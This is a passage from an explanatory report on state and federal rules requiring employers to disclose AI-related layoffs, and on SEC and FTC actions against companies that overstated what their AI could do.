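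New York asks employers filing layoff notices to tick a box if "technological innovation or automation" contributed to the layoffs, and then to name the technology. National Law Review's *New York WARN Act* (2026) reports that over 160 companies filed notices in a little more than a year and none ticked the box. Morgan Stanley was one of those companies, according to HR Grapevine's *NYC labor data reveals zero cases of AI-driven layoffs* (2026). As of December, *These states require companies to admit AI is taking your job* (Giella, 2026) still reported no AI notices.

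Chance alone probably doesn't explain why none of the 160 companies ticked the box. Employers nationally attributed about 5% of the job cuts they announced in 2025 to AI. If AI had contributed to 5% of the New York layoffs and every employer had answered honestly, the chance of no company ticking the box would be less than one in 3,000. But the national figure is a share of jobs, and a few big announcements dominate it, so the share of companies could be lower. If AI had played a part at only 1% of the companies, there would be about a one in five chance that none of the 160 would tick the box. The result could mean that AI caused very few mass layoffs in New York or that employers kept quiet about it, and it can't show which.

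The wording gives employers good reasons to leave the box empty. The state changed its form but not the law behind it, and National Law Review notes that employers may therefore not know whether they must answer, what counts as automation, or whether AI has to be the only cause. Roberta Reardon, New York's labor commissioner, acknowledged before the question took effect that defining an AI-related layoff would be difficult, according to Bloomberg Law's *AI's Power to Replace Workers Faces New Scrutiny, Starting in NY*. Michael Goldfarb, an employment lawyer whom Giella interviewed, said that without clear guidance "a checkbox is only going to be a checkbox."

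California's rule is more demanding. Under the signed text in GovBuddy's *SB 951* (2026), an employer must put "This notice is for a technology displacement" at the top of its notice if AI or other automation causes a mass layoff "in whole or in substantial part." The notice must also list the number, occupation and location of the layoffs due to automation, the job functions the technology will perform, and the type of system. The state will publish summaries every quarter. Giella says the law takes effect in July 2027, but KQED's *California Will Soon Require Employers to State It Plainly* (2026) says January 1. The January date is probably right, because the text sets no date and California laws normally take effect on January 1 of the following year.

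If SB 951 applied to the company that cut 400 support posts, and everyone except the 120 people who moved lost their jobs, 280 people would receive notices. AI caused 100 of those layoffs, or 36%, and the employer would have to decide whether that is "substantial", a word the law doesn't define. If it decided that it was, the notice would give a figure of 100, which is much more informative than the 400 in the press release. The notice wouldn't show the other 120 posts that AI removed, because nobody was laid off from them.

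Notices under SB 951 also cover functions that "will be automated". An employer can truthfully list a function before the software works, so the notices will mix layoffs made in anticipation of automation with real replacement. The rule covers only sites with at least 75 employees that lay off 50 or more within 30 days. Littler's *California Amends its WARN Act (Again)* (2026) notes that those thresholds haven't changed, and neither have the penalties, which run to $500 a day for failing to give notice. If a notice that omits AI counts as a failure, the penalty for 60 days would be $30,000, which a large company worried about its reputation could consider a small price for not disclosing AI's role.

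Earlier versions of California's SB 951 would have required employers to notify the state whenever they permanently stopped hiring for a position because of AI, according to CalMatters' *SB 951* (2026). This was the most useful part of the bill, because the evidence on young workers suggests that AI affects jobs mainly by reducing hiring. The final law replaces the notices with a single state report on hiring, due by January 2028. The California Chamber of Commerce opposed the bill because of compliance costs and possible penalties, according to Xinhua's *California governor signs laws to protect workers from AI risks* (2026).

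New York's legislature has passed the AI Labor Information Act, which would make listed companies and businesses with more than 50 employees report every year how many people AI displaced, how many vacant jobs they chose not to fill because of it, and how many jobs it created. The New York State Senate's *Hinchey, Bronson, Labor Coalition Call for Signing of AI Labor Information Act* (2026) says the Department of Labor would publish the results by sector, region and size of business. A reader could use those totals to judge whether AI is displacing people in insurance, for example, but not at a particular insurer such as Allstate. The first reports would be due on March 1, 2027, according to Thompson Coburn's *New York Legislature Passes AI Workforce Impact Disclosure Bill*.

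National Law Review describes another New York bill that would be more useful for testing individual claims, because it would require employers to describe the tasks they were automating and name the AI vendor. Reporters could then question the vendor as well. The bill would also fine deliberate offenders up to $10,000 a day, twenty times California's maximum, but it has only been introduced. A Connecticut rule that ties layoff notices to AI has been in force since October, so its first results may come before California's.

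Senators Mark Warner, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, introduced the federal bill in 2025. Under the bill, the Department of Labor would collect figures on layoffs linked to AI from businesses and federal agencies, and publish the totals. A House version followed in June 2026, and Giella quotes its co-sponsor Sara Jacobs as saying the data would also cover hiring and retraining. Hawley argued for the bill by saying experts project that AI could push unemployment to 10–20% within five years. Axios attributed the same range to Amodei, whose company sells AI, and the data collected under the bill could test that forecast.

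All these rules let the employer decide whether AI was the cause. They would record employers' explanations more carefully than Challenger's count does, and under penalty, but the explanations would still be the employers' own. The rules also miss small cuts. TechSpot's *New York hospital replaces 12 nurses with AI* (2026) reports that the nurses' union blamed AI when Montefiore Medical Center in the Bronx laid off 12 nurses in 2026. Twelve layoffs are too few to require a notice in New York, so the public heard about AI only because of the union, which had its own reasons to blame it.

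### Penalties for false claims about AI

Regulators have punished companies for overstating what their AI does, though the best-known cases concern products and investments rather than layoffs. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates what companies tell investors, brought its first such cases in March 2024. Two investment advisers, Delphia and Global Predictions, paid a combined $400,000 to settle charges that they had made false claims about using AI.

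The SEC's January 2025 order against Presto Automation comes closest to a job-loss claim. Presto sold restaurants a voice system for taking drive-through orders, and told investors the system removed the need for human order-takers. The SEC found that the vast majority of orders still needed a person to step in. In the terms of the table of claims, Presto presented a deployed system as one that worked unaided. The SEC imposed no fine, citing the company's cooperation and poor finances.

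In April 2025 the SEC and federal prosecutors charged Albert Saniger, the founder of the shopping app Nate, who had raised more than $40 million by saying that AI completed customers' purchases. Prosecutors alleged that workers in the Philippines had completed them by hand. If so, the supposed automation had moved work to cheaper labour, as in the case of the 80 contractor posts in the headcount example.

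Cases like these are revealing because investigators can demand logs and internal messages that outsiders never see. But they often come years after the statements and cover only a handful of companies. Investors could in principle sue an employer that falsely told them AI had made its staff unnecessary, but they would have trouble winning, because AI is usually one cause among several and the company could argue that it sincerely thought AI was the main one. A false number is easier to challenge, as with Presto's claim about the share of orders its machine could handle, because the SEC could count the orders.

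The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) protects customers, including small businesses, from deceptive selling. In August 2025 it sued Air AI, which sold software that was supposed to hold phone conversations in place of human sales and service staff. The FTC alleges that the company deceived small businesses about how much they would earn and whether they could get refunds, and that some lost as much as $250,000. Because the case is more about these promises than the software, a ruling that Air AI misled buyers might reveal little about how many phone agents such a product can replace.

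An earlier FTC case dealt with replacement more directly. DoNotPay advertised a "robot lawyer", and the FTC objected that the company had never tested whether its output matched a human lawyer's. DoNotPay agreed to pay $193,000. By the same principle, any seller who says AI can do a professional's job needs evidence before making the claim.

The FTC's rules would apply to a vendor that promised a customer it could dismiss 400 support staff when the vendor's own tests showed otherwise. They fit an executive's forecast on a podcast much less well, because a forecast is an opinion about the future and nobody buys anything on the spot. They don't obviously cover an employer that blames AI for layoffs after losing customers, because that employer isn't selling AI. Employees who know how many calls were coming in are best placed to dispute that kind of claim, as the union at Commonwealth Bank did.
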